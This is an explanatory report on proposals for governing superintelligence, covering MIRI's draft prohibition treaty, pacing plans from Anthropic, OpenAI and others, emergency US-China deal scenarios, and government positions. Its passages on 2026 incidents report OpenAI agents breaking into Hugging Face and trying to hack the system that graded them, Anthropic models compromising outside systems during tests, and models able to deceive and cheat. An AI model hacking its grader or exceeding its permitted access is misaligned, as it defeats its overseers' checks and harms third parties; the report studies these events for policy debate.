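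The reason to prohibit superintelligence now, rather than wait and stop just before the dangerous point, is that nobody can reliably predict how much training will produce a dangerous ability. A developer might discover that a single large training run had gone well past that point. Scher and colleagues would therefore set conservative limits that are probably lower than necessary.

They also argue that a dangerous model is much harder to govern once it exists. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors have a reasonable chance of finding. But if a finished model could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments would also have to police *inference* (the everyday use of trained models), which would require far more intrusive controls. They would also need these controls for a model that could do much of the work of AI research, because it might find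 better algorithms that made up for a shortage of chips. On this view, a capability threshold that triggers a meeting after such a model appears would come too late.

### The draft agreement

Miotti and Akash Wasil had drafted a simpler treaty two years earlier, in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). States would ban any AI system that took more than a set amount of computing power to develop, along with any human-level AI or ASI. They would meet at least once a year to review the cap, since better algorithms would let developers build more capable systems with less computing power. Negotiators would later create an international agency, which could lift the cap if there was "compelling evidence" that the agency could build such systems safely.

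The MIRI draft keeps the compute cap and adds measures to prevent evasion. The United States and China would lead a coalition open to every other state. Members would promise not to build ASI or let anyone else build it on their territory. They would ban any training run above the cap (10²⁴ operations, less than many leading models had used by 2025) and supervise runs somewhat below it. To enforce these limits, all but small clusters of AI chips would have to move into monitored facilities, where inspectors could check what the chips were doing.

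The drafters use the training limits partly because nobody could prove that an unfinished system would become an ASI. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanied the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explicitly counts any unauthorised development beyond the limits as an attempt to create ASI. Under that version, a company could not defend itself by saying that it had only wanted to build a better chatbot.

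People could keep using existing AI models under the agreement, and the coalition would make exceptions for narrow systems such as self-driving cars and medical tools. The drafters still admit that the agreement would have substantial drawbacks. The world would give up some useful AI, the United States would lose its technological lead, inspections could expose secrets, and companies and financial markets would suffer.

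### Why the draft restricts research

The most unusual part of the agreement is its limits on research. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" but think a compute cap would fail without them. AI improves through better algorithms as well as larger training runs, so a limit on only one would let progress continue through the other.

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, or 243 (3⁵) over five years. By their figures, a single H100, the Nvidia chip that the draft uses as its unit of computing power, would need about 32 years to carry out a training run at the cap. After five years of such progress, it could produce an equally capable model in about seven weeks. A model trained at today's cap is meant to be safe, but the computation needed to train a dangerous one would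 fall at the same rate. Eventually home computers could train one, and governments would have to monitor those too or give up on preventing it. Scher and colleagues doubt that such monitoring would be feasible and think it would be wrong in any case.

Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of about seven, according to one estimate that the drafters cite. That is nearly two years of ordinary progress. A coalition could plan for a steady decline by lowering its cap every year, but it might get no warning of a jump. Somebody might also find a very different approach that needs few chips, and then a system built around counting chips would not help much.

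The agreement would therefore restrict work on more efficient AI chips, on training spread across many sites, and on general training methods that bring AI significantly closer to superintelligence or make it much cheaper to reach. The coalition's technical body would decide which topics researchers could pursue under supervision and which they had to abandon. One precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made some nuclear information secret from the moment anyone thought of it.

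Nuclear secrecy is an imperfect model, because so much AI research is already public. The drafters argue that their plan is feasible because there are few experts. They estimate that leading companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, while around 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Governments could interview many of them and protect whistleblowers, which would probably expose a large secret project. Scher and colleagues concede that a handful of people working on a new approach with ordinary computers might go undetected. This is probably the weakest point in their plan.

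The restrictions could also slow the research that would make ASI safe. Some critics who share MIRI's fears argue that safety researchers learn most from the most capable models they can study without undue risk, and need a lot of computing power for experiments. Banning better models would leave these researchers with old ones. The drafters would exempt safe uses and could authorise some safety work, but they think gaining time matters more than having better models to study.

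### Countries outside the agreement and the use of force

The drafters estimate that a halt by the United States alone would gain about six months before Chinese companies caught up. A deal between the United States and China without enforcement elsewhere would gain perhaps a couple of years. The agreement therefore has to be enforceable against countries that refuse to join.

MIRI proposes to deal with countries outside the treaty mainly by restricting their supply of chips. Nvidia and other American companies design most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of them, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the most advanced ones. If the coalition included these countries and China, non-members would find it almost impossible to replace their chips as the old ones wore out. Members could also refuse to import AI services from non-members, while countries that joined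 would get access to shared computing clusters and help with the cost of monitoring. Member states would prohibit their citizens from funding, teaching or carrying out banned research anywhere, so researchers could not escape the rules by moving abroad.

MIRI hopes that countries will adhere to an ASI agreement at least as closely as they do to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Almost every country has joined the NPT, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway. The world has survived those exceptions, whereas MIRI argues that a single ASI could kill everyone. An ASI agreement would therefore have to do better than the NPT, and the main reason to hope it could is that advanced chips are hard to make.

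If these measures failed, Article XII of the draft would allow members to take "Protective Actions". A member with credible evidence that any state or group was trying to build ASI could sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize its chips or destroy its facilities by military force. Except in an emergency, it would first have to try other means, such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It would have to limit harm to civilians, explain publicly what it was attacking and why, and stop once the threat was gone. It could not use the operation to seize territory or change a government.

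Other members would agree in advance not to treat such an action as aggression or retaliate against it. The drafters argue that writing this down makes the threat more credible and harder to abuse. They base the right to act on self-defence under the UN Charter, which they extend to cover pre-emptive action. That extension is disputed in international law.

Their precedents include the Stuxnet computer worm, which damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. In each case, powerful states attacked a much weaker one that had no nuclear weapons. None of these is much evidence of what would happen if the United States found a secret project in China, or the reverse. A country that had never joined the treaty would also not have promised not to retaliate. MIRI's *Summary* replies that states aware of the danger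 of ASI might attack one another's projects even without a treaty, and that the agreement would give them better options to try first.

### The six stages

Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to adopt all this at once. Appendix C of their paper describes a staged agreement that begins with measures not far from what the United States and China have already discussed:

1. **Laying the foundation.** The American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration on responsible AI. They rule out certain uses and promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, including power grids, banks, hospitals and election systems. Both governments start tracking chips and research, declare some of what they find, and pay for early work on verification. They also begin talking to other interested countries.
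2. **Transparency and communication.** Senior AI and cybersecurity officials get secure channels to one another. Each year the two governments exchange confidential details of their most consequential AI systems, including what those systems can do and where their data centres are, but not the models themselves. They notify each other before major training runs and deployments. Other countries start to make voluntary disclosures and safety commitments.
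3. **Commitments and limits.** The United States and China lead negotiations on the compute cap, the consolidation of chips and the restrictions on research. They test ways of checking how chips are used, so that the later agreement has working methods behind it.
4. **The formal agreement.** The coalition puts the full set of measures into effect.
5. **Preparing for ASI.** Governments and researchers use the time to work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), as well as unemployment, misuse and concentration of power. They also strengthen critical infrastructure and adapt the agreement as circumstances change.
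6. **Safe superintelligence.** The world applies the solutions and builds ASI under continuing international safeguards.

The paper calls this "a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation". It follows the history of arms control, in which rivals often built some trust before accepting limits, and it gives governments a step they can take while they are unwilling to do more. MIRI was blunter about smaller first steps. In a footnote to its book-related draft, it advised against measures that let AI development continue for the time being, because the situation was "already clearly out-of-hand".

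Development would continue through the first two stages. The promise about cyberattacks is a red line on use, and advance notice of a training run does not stop anyone from carrying it out. Governments would only negotiate real limits in the third stage and apply them in the fourth. The appendix sets no dates and names no event that would oblige governments to move to the next stage, so they could stay in the second stage for years while companies trained more capable models.

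By December 2026, the United States and China had made a partial start with the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, which the appendix treats as something to build on, and an agreement to set up an incident channel, which resembles one item from the second stage. They had not publicly promised not to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on each other's power grids or hospitals, and neither had agreed to announce its large training runs.

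The first steps are so similar to those of the red-lines camp that the two groups could support the same measures for some time, even though their final goals differ. Scher and colleagues would use the early stages to find the chips and develop the inspections that a halt needs, so they have a reason to put tracking and verification ahead of measures such as a ban on social scoring. But a government that suspected the sequence would end in a halt might refuse the first step.

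### Is there any political will?

Scher and colleagues concede that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in 2025 to halt AI development, but argue that leaders would act if they understood the danger. MIRI's later summary adds that political will for a policy is often missing "right up until it suddenly isn't", perhaps because of a crisis or a near miss. This is true of policies that were eventually adopted, but many others never gained enough support. The argument is therefore a better reason to have a treaty text ready than to expect that states will adopt one.

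In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic then reviewed its own security tests and found that its models had compromised the systems of three outside organisations, apparently because of a misunderstanding with its testing partner about internet access. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) presents these incidents as the background to a British bill to ban superintelligence, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced that September.

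More than 70 British MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, then asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back the bill and to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek an international agreement. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). ControlAI both drafted the bill and published the lawmakers' letter, so much of the British campaign is the work of one organisation.

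In the United States that same month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on ASI. Their bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had written safety rules. It would require the government to seek international agreements to prevent ASI anywhere, according to the senator's announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, but it is unlikely to pass a Congress that has struggled to agree on much weaker rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

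The two bills also show that politicians who want to ban superintelligence do not yet agree on what it is. Sobel's bill covers systems that could seriously damage national security by getting around or disabling human authorities. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Some models already on sale arguably fit that description, though they are far from ASI in the sense of outperforming people at everything. A treaty would need one definition, which would determine whether it banned only future systems or some existing ones too.

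Governments have shown even less interest in a ban than legislators. Robert Trager, an Oxford researcher on AI governance, wrote in Foreign Affairs on 3 December 2026 that there was little hope for now of a binding US-China treaty on the pace of AI development, because each country seems to believe it must outdo the other. A prohibition would constrain them more than a limit on pace. Even the Future of Life Institute has added more immediate demands to its call for prohibition. In *Statement: World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026), its president, Anthony Aguirre, asked every country to license AI companies, make them liable for harm and halt recursive self-improvement. Governments could adopt all of these measures without waiting for a treaty.

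Other supporters of a prohibition see the lack of political will as a reason to hurry. Hinton warned in November that Congress had "maybe a year" left to act, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Miotti argues that better algorithms and chips could make monitoring impossible within a few years. If so, by the time governments are willing to sign a treaty, it may be too late to enforce one.

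### Could governments abuse it?

Under the agreement, governments would know where AI chips are, could monitor large training runs, and would have a reason to question researchers about their work. An authoritarian state could use all of this against its citizens. Scher and colleagues accept that risk but think the alternative is worse. If a private company built an ASI that obeyed its makers, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. They add that the US government already inspects nuclear sites and restricts some research, and that shared international control and narrowly defined powers would reduce abuse.

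Their comparison depends on ASI being controllable, because nobody gains power from an ASI they can't control. MIRI thinks an uncontrollable ASI is more likely with present methods. If so, the main reason to accept the surveillance is to prevent extinction, and preventing concentration of power is secondary. The proposed safeguards would also protect researchers better in some countries than in others. An American researcher would have some chance of successfully challenging an unfair investigation in court, but a Chinese researcher would have much less.

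### How long would a halt last, and how would it end?

The drafters want an agreement that could last for decades, so that governments can wait if alignment turns out to be hard. They do not claim to know that it will take that long. Experts disagree widely about its difficulty, and a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially. However, it is easier to end a long halt early than to extend a short one after companies have planned for its end.

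But a long halt has its own dangers. Governments change, and over thirty years any of them would have many chances to leave or cheat. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders could one day have to choose between the risk that a secret project builds ASI first and the risk of abandoning the agreement to build it themselves. Leaders would then face the race that the agreement was supposed to prevent, perhaps with less warning.

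Some AI companies hope to shorten the wait by having AI systems do alignment research. The drafters consider this an irresponsible gamble, because the first systems with human-level research skills may not solve the problem quickly, and building more capable ones to help would bring back the danger. People would also need good reason to trust the work of systems that might not share their goals. The critics who want to study more capable models reply that researchers could test how much useful work they can safely get from each new system and go no further than those tests justify. Neither side can yet show that it is right, because nobody knows how wide the range is between systems capable enough to help and systems capable enough to escape control.

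The agreement does have an exit plan, although critics also complain that it lacks one. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had a record of solving problems over several years and broadly agreed that their methods would work on ASI. They would also want strong controls on misuse and a cautious, globally monitored project to build ASI. Leaders could add other conditions, such as a plan for unemployment.

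The draft provides no way to tell when researchers have met these conditions. A method that works on today's models may fail on an ASI, and the agreement would prevent anyone from building a system close to an ASI to test it. Scientists might therefore never reach the necessary consensus, or might reach it on weak evidence. MIRI's supporters reply that people in twenty years will know more about the problem and can set better tests than anyone could write now. That is reasonable, but governments would have to accept a halt without knowing what would end it. Some critics would rather slow development than stop it, so that safety researchers could keep working on better models as they arrived.

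## The case for a quick interim deal on the pace of development

Supporters of *pacing* want to slow the growth of AI capabilities, without halting development, so that safety work can keep up. They want the first serious agreement to address the speed of progress. A ban on AI-launched missiles would not slow a company that is automating its own research, and they doubt there is enough time to negotiate a full treaty, which could take years. Some therefore want a rough *interim deal* first and a stronger one later.

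Many of these supporters work for the companies that would have to slow down. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude models were writing 80% of its code and proposing research directions. One of its co-founders wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", Semafor reported.

### The employees' letter

The following month, more than 1,300 employees of American AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Those tools would have to show that a slowdown was happening and hold every company to the same rules at the same time, according to Fortune (2026). Slowing down together matters because a company that does so alone may lose customers to its rivals.

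The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet, which probably made the letter easier to sign. OpenAI and Anthropic posted messages of support from their official accounts. On the same day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told an interviewer that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*.

Fist and Khan work at the Institute for Progress, an American think tank that tested the letter's reasoning in a longer report. The institute identified three claims behind the letter: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would pose serious risks, and that an option to slow down is a good response. It found some evidence for the first claim, but the signs of acceleration were mixed. Anthropic's own figures suggested that capabilities were improving faster with its Mythos models, while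 independent measurements by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as of August. The institute considered the other two claims plausible but hard to measure.

Critics suspected the signatories of hyping their products or of seeking rules that would shut out competitors. O'Callahan (2026), a programmer who signed, answered in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* that everyone he knew on the list was sincere. He may well be right, but sincere employees could still end up with rules that favour their employers.

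### Amodei's three steps

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a fuller plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was the Hugging Face break-in, in which OpenAI's agents sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

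Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because researchers could not have used the time well. Models then could not deceive or cheat in any significant way, so studying them would have revealed little about those problems. Current models can do both, and Amodei argued that studying them for an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. MIRI's drafters, by contrast, would give up better models to gain more time.

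The plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take in strict order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, ongoing access like that of employees. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
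2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need help from governments, partly because competition law restricts what rival companies may agree among themselves.
3. **Coordination with authoritarian governments.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with countries such as China, as far as they can verify compliance.

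The third step has four levels, according to *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion piece by the policy specialist Aditya Sinha in The New Indian Express. Governments would start with a ban on AI assistance for biological weapons. At the second level, they would require developers to test powerful models for cybersecurity, biological and alignment risks before release. The third level, a more ambitious agreement, would set a mutual "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. The fourth is a full pause, which Amodei considers unlikely because compliance would be so hard to verify.

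With China, then, Amodei would begin much as the red-lines campaigners would, with a narrow prohibition that nobody has much reason to refuse. A limit on the speed of development would come third. He proposes a quick deal only among American companies and their allies, and even there he wants any slowdown to be "limited by the lead" they hold over Chinese developers (quoted in Shultz, 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*).

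To protect that lead, Amodei would keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, guard against the theft of models, and stop Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones without permission. He expects that a wider lead over the next three to five years would give both countries more room to negotiate. That timeline fits poorly with a warning about the next 6 to 12 months. If the warning is right, the first two steps would have to provide nearly all the protection.

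Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support. Altman promised to let evaluators into OpenAI, while Musk wrote only "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* judged that neither had endorsed the whole plan. The two governments were hostile. Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins", and Global Times called the plan an attempt to curb China's AI development, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

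### Five principles and a delayed model

Amodei turned to legislation on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, dismissed a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposed five principles for a law on frontier AI. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets them out in detail:

1. Companies would assess the risks when they start training a frontier model and when they start using it internally, as well as before release. They would also disclose serious incidents.
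2. A government agency or an accredited third party would test models and audit companies. The authorities could block a model's release, or its training and use inside the company, if it posed an unacceptable risk.
3. Companies would give independent evaluators access close to that of employees.
4. After training a much more capable model, a company would wait roughly 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation. The regulator could extend the wait.
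5. Models that reached a given level of ability would have to meet matching standards of safety and security. If they did not, the authorities could stop their training or deployment.

The fourth principle is the speed limit. Even if AI systems could do all the research and training instantly, a wait of 60 to 90 days would limit the loop to four to six rounds a year, and human researchers would have time to study each new model. But the wait applies only after a large jump in ability. A company could try to avoid it by making many small improvements, so the regulator would need a good definition of a large jump.

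Anthropic began a milder version on its own. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research into making the next generation more capable. A 14-day wait alone would allow up to 26 training rounds a year. The company also delayed the start of pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks. It wants to improve its models' alignment and better protect their weights first, and Mynavi News reports that it will wait longer if that work is not finished. Smaller-scale research continues. Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, and more than 100 others will follow.

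Anthropic will have to give something up to carry out these measures, which makes its support for pacing more credible than a signature would. But the measures do not bind its rivals, and a US law based on the five principles would not bind China.

### A deal made in an emergency

Other supporters of pacing expect an agreement with Beijing to be rushed. In a scenario one of them posted on an online forum in September 2026, the president becomes alarmed about superintelligence and summons the heads of the AI companies and the top national security advisers to the White House. Some of the companies admit they have no good plan for slowing down, and nobody is sure what China would do.

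The model for a quick deal is the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when President John F. Kennedy and about fifteen advisers made the key decisions over thirteen days, with incomplete information and quarrels inside both the American and Soviet governments. Treaties take far longer. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took three years to negotiate and two more to enter into force.

In the scenario, the first scramble lasts two to four weeks and ends in a rough agreement. Three phases follow. The first is the interim deal, which gains about three months and relies mainly on the president's executive powers. In the second, governments replace it with a durable agreement among all nations that reliably prevents uncontrollable AI. The third is safe superintelligence, if people want it and have worked out how to build it.

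The interim deal would have five main parts:

- Companies would keep developing AI for now but stop before unconstrained recursive self-improvement. Governments might enforce this through strict requirements on data centres above a certain size.
- The president would persuade the main American companies to sign a "Pacing Charter", setting out what they will not do and how they will check on one another. Signing would be voluntary, but everyone could see who was keeping to it.
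- The United States would use a mixture of rewards and threats to bring China into the deal. Its lead would let it start alone, though not go far.
- Governments would watch the few data centres capable of such large training runs by methods they already trust: spies, satellites and inspections.
- Meanwhile they would pay for a crash programme in verification technology, on the model of Operation Warp Speed, the American effort to develop COVID-19 vaccines.

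This scenario assumes that fewer than 100 people now work seriously on how to monitor and verify frontier AI. A crisis deal would bring in far more money and talent. Excellent tools probably won't be funded without such a deal, so a government that waits for them before signing will probably not get them. The specialists should therefore prepare what officials could use within weeks and leave elaborate cryptographic schemes for later.

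Jeremie and Edouard Harris, whose company Gladstone AI wrote an assessment of catastrophic AI risk for the US government in 2024, also expect an emergency deal. Jeremie Harris told Shapira in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that a treaty is "a non-starter" because the Senate would have to ratify it. The brothers expect Trump and Xi to negotiate with each other directly once an AI incident has killed people, perhaps by cutting off electricity to millions for a month. They are less confident about improvised verification, and Jeremie Harris warned that the technology needed to be sure China had stopped does not exist today.

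The missile crisis gives some support to that worry. Kennedy had aerial photographs of the Soviet missile sites, and the Americans could later watch from the air as the missiles left. But a government could learn little from a photograph of a data centre about what the chips inside were computing.

### OpenAI's limits and the Institute for Progress's thresholds

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a different proposal a few hours after Amodei's second essay. They want common industry standards to limit how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. They argue that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if it went far beyond what they could understand. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and as people become more capable.

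OpenAI would set a series of capability thresholds, using perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text) alongside other tests. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. For the first threshold, the main question would be whether people could still monitor what the model was doing, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI had already suspended the training and evaluation of its strongest models in September to work on safety and security, at what it called a "real competitive cost".

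In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called this proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) noted that OpenAI left open who would enforce the limits and what governments would do. The proposal is therefore closer to an invitation to other companies than to a draft agreement between states.

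The Institute for Progress wants conditional pacing, in which experts would specify in advance which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and at what level. If a company passed one of these thresholds, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power to safety research or to making existing AI more widely useful. Capabilities could still grow much faster than they do today.

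Two of the institute's 23 recommendations concern other countries. The institute wants the US government to use its new AI dialogue with China to draft joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in capabilities, and to prepare ways of verifying them. It also wants countries with national AI institutes to work together on the same subjects. At home, it recommends building a fully verifiable data centre and developing ways to monitor foreign computing power without the foreign country's cooperation. A future president could use all of these measures in an emergency, but none of them would slow AI development before then.

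### What each proposal would restrict

| Proposal | What it would restrict | Would it bind China? |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter | Nothing yet; it seeks the tools for a later slowdown | Only through a later agreement |
| Amodei's five principles | Using a much more capable model to build its successor for 60 to 90 days; training or releasing models that fail safety standards | No |
| Amodei's third step | Help with biological weapons, then untested releases, then the speed of self-improvement | Yes, if it agreed |
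| Emergency interim deal | Unconstrained recursive self-improvement, for about three months at first | Yes |
| OpenAI's evolving limits | Models beyond an agreed level of ability, until developers demonstrate safeguards | Not specified |
| Institute for Progress | Automated research above a risk threshold, through incentives | Only through joint guidelines |

The emergency deal is the only one that would place an early limit on the speed of development in both countries, and the only one that depends on a crisis. It combines a research limit with controls on large data centres, so its supporters would start with a much broader agreement than a ban on particular uses and accept weak enforcement in exchange.

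### Could a country cheat?

A loose deal may be easy to break. Amodei's model for a speed limit is SALT, the talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped their missiles. Sinha objects in The New Indian Express that satellites can count missiles, whereas a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks from outside like one where it is answering questions. The nuclear powers that signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 1963 left out underground tests because they could not detect them from a distance. Negotiators who followed that example might have to leave self-improvement out of a deal.

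Supporters of the emergency deal can answer that it needs less certainty about compliance than a permanent treaty. A government that cheated for three months would gain only three months, and it would have to hide the work in one of the few data centres that its rival was watching most closely. Inspectors inside the companies would see more than satellites could, if both governments let them in. This answer is reasonable for the first three months, but it becomes weaker if the second phase is late and governments keep extending the first, since a secret project would then have longer to get ahead.

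### Bad terms that last

The rough terms might also be hard to improve later. Even the emergency scenario's supporters expect the president to make quick decisions that are hard to reverse. Sinha warns that a rule requiring certificates for models above a certain ability would preserve the ranking of companies on the day it took effect. A similar problem would arise between countries. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Salib wants the United States to use the threat of "throttling" to obtain a mutual pacing deal.

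China may not want a deal on the pace of development. Chan (2026) points out in *China is scared of AI* that Chinese companies and officials think runaway self-improvement is still a long way off, and that the companies are trying to catch up. Sinha cites a mathematical model of a two-country race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In the model, when the leader pauses and the other country sprints to overtake it, greater fear of catastrophe ends the sprint, but cutting the pursuer's chip supply does not. If the model is right, sharing evidence about incidents with Beijing would do more for an interim deal than tighter export controls.

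A fixed end date would make bad terms easier to escape, but companies that kept buying chips during the slowdown could leap ahead when it ended. Those who stood to gain from resuming, or from never resuming, would also try to influence the decision. The scenario presents these problems as questions for the president's advisers and does not answer them.

A rushed deal is also more likely to have bad terms. The Institute for Progress worries that frightened politicians will choose crude measures, such as a ban on new data centres. It recommends preparing better ones now, as do those who expect a scramble.

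### Slowing down on the way to superintelligence

Many critics object that pacing would give people more time before ASI arrives but still allow it to be built. Representative Greg Casar responded to Amodei's November essay by again calling for a ban on "AI too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports several of the five principles but argues that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence with inadequate safety standards and encouraging others to do the same.

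Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks that making the risk very small would take a slowdown of many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so a domestic law could not provide it. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Lifland would resume only if Beijing seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing the race.

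Amodei replies that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. Altman and Brockman say they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control over the future. But in both cases, the company itself would decide whether that point had come.

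The emergency deal assumes less about the eventual outcome, because superintelligence comes only in its last phase and only if people want it. MIRI's supporters could accept a three-month deal in the hope of turning it into a long halt, and Anthropic's could accept it expecting development to continue under better safeguards. They would have to settle that disagreement in the second phase, while the interim deal was running out.

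## The case for dialogue and deterrence without binding limits

Red lines, a prohibition and an interim deal would all require governments to accept limits on what they or their companies may build. Some officials and researchers favour talks between the United States and China but think neither country should accept such limits yet. Some of them expect the United States to win the race and don't want to constrain it, while others doubt that rivals so suspicious of each other can do much more than exchange warnings. A few strategists think the fear of sabotage could restrain both countries without any agreement.

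### Why the US government refuses to bind itself

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that "we totally reject global governance of AI" (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026). At the UN Security Council in September, he argued that the United States was already keeping the technology safe, so there was "not a reason to pause its further development" (News, *US totally rejects any attempt to control superintelligence*, 2026). He wants each country to make its own rules through its legislature.

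The administration's main reason for rejecting binding limits is America's lead in AI. Trump told the General Assembly that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot" and would stay there, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reports that he would leave oversight of AI to the Justice Department. Seth (2026), in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, reported that Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the dialogue with China, had said in June that the biggest risk for America was China getting ahead. But the administration leaves some room for cooperation. The same month, Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, saw "potential benefits" in coordinating with other countries on certain security threats, according to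 Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026).

If the worst outcome is coming second, a limit that slows only the leader is a bad idea. A limit that slowed both countries equally would preserve the lead, so the objection to a mutual limit has to be that China would not keep it. *AI Dialogue with China*, a paper from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, supports this objection with historical examples. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, five powers capped the tonnage of their battleships. When Japan withdrew in 1934, the others had spent years designing their navies around limits that Japan no longer observed. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly violated it on an enormous scale. R Street thinks AI is even less suited to a treaty, because there is no measure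 like tonnage to cap and a research programme that broke the limits would look just like one that complied.

These examples are weaker than they first appear. The naval treaty restrained Japan too, and for twelve years, far longer than an interim deal on AI would need to last. The United States had renounced its own biological weapons in 1969, before the convention existed, so the treaty did not make it give up a programme it wanted to keep. But the Soviet case does show that a government can hide a huge programme while party to a treaty that has no inspectors.

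Washington has not bound its own companies either. Trump and the leaders of six of them signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", which Trump called "morally binding". In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the committee that screens foreign investment for security risks notes that the signatories "believe" each company "should" adopt four layers of controls and audits, but the only thing they say they "will" do is meet regularly. American negotiators have no domestic limit to extend, so they could not offer China much even if they wanted to.

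Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the modest results of the September 2026 summit may already be close to the most that US-China relations allow. At a panel covered by VOA, McGuire said the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes it hard to agree on anything that would affect the race. McGuire still thinks talks could help each government understand the risks. If Bessent's account of the Shenzhen meeting is right, Trump and Xi have since gone somewhat further than they did at the summit, though not in writing.

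### What China's government has said

Chinese officials ask for more international regulation than American officials do, but on terms that would not slow China down. The Chinese government has called for human control of AI. It also said in its account of the September summit, as quoted by Lonergan, that the two countries could "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI".

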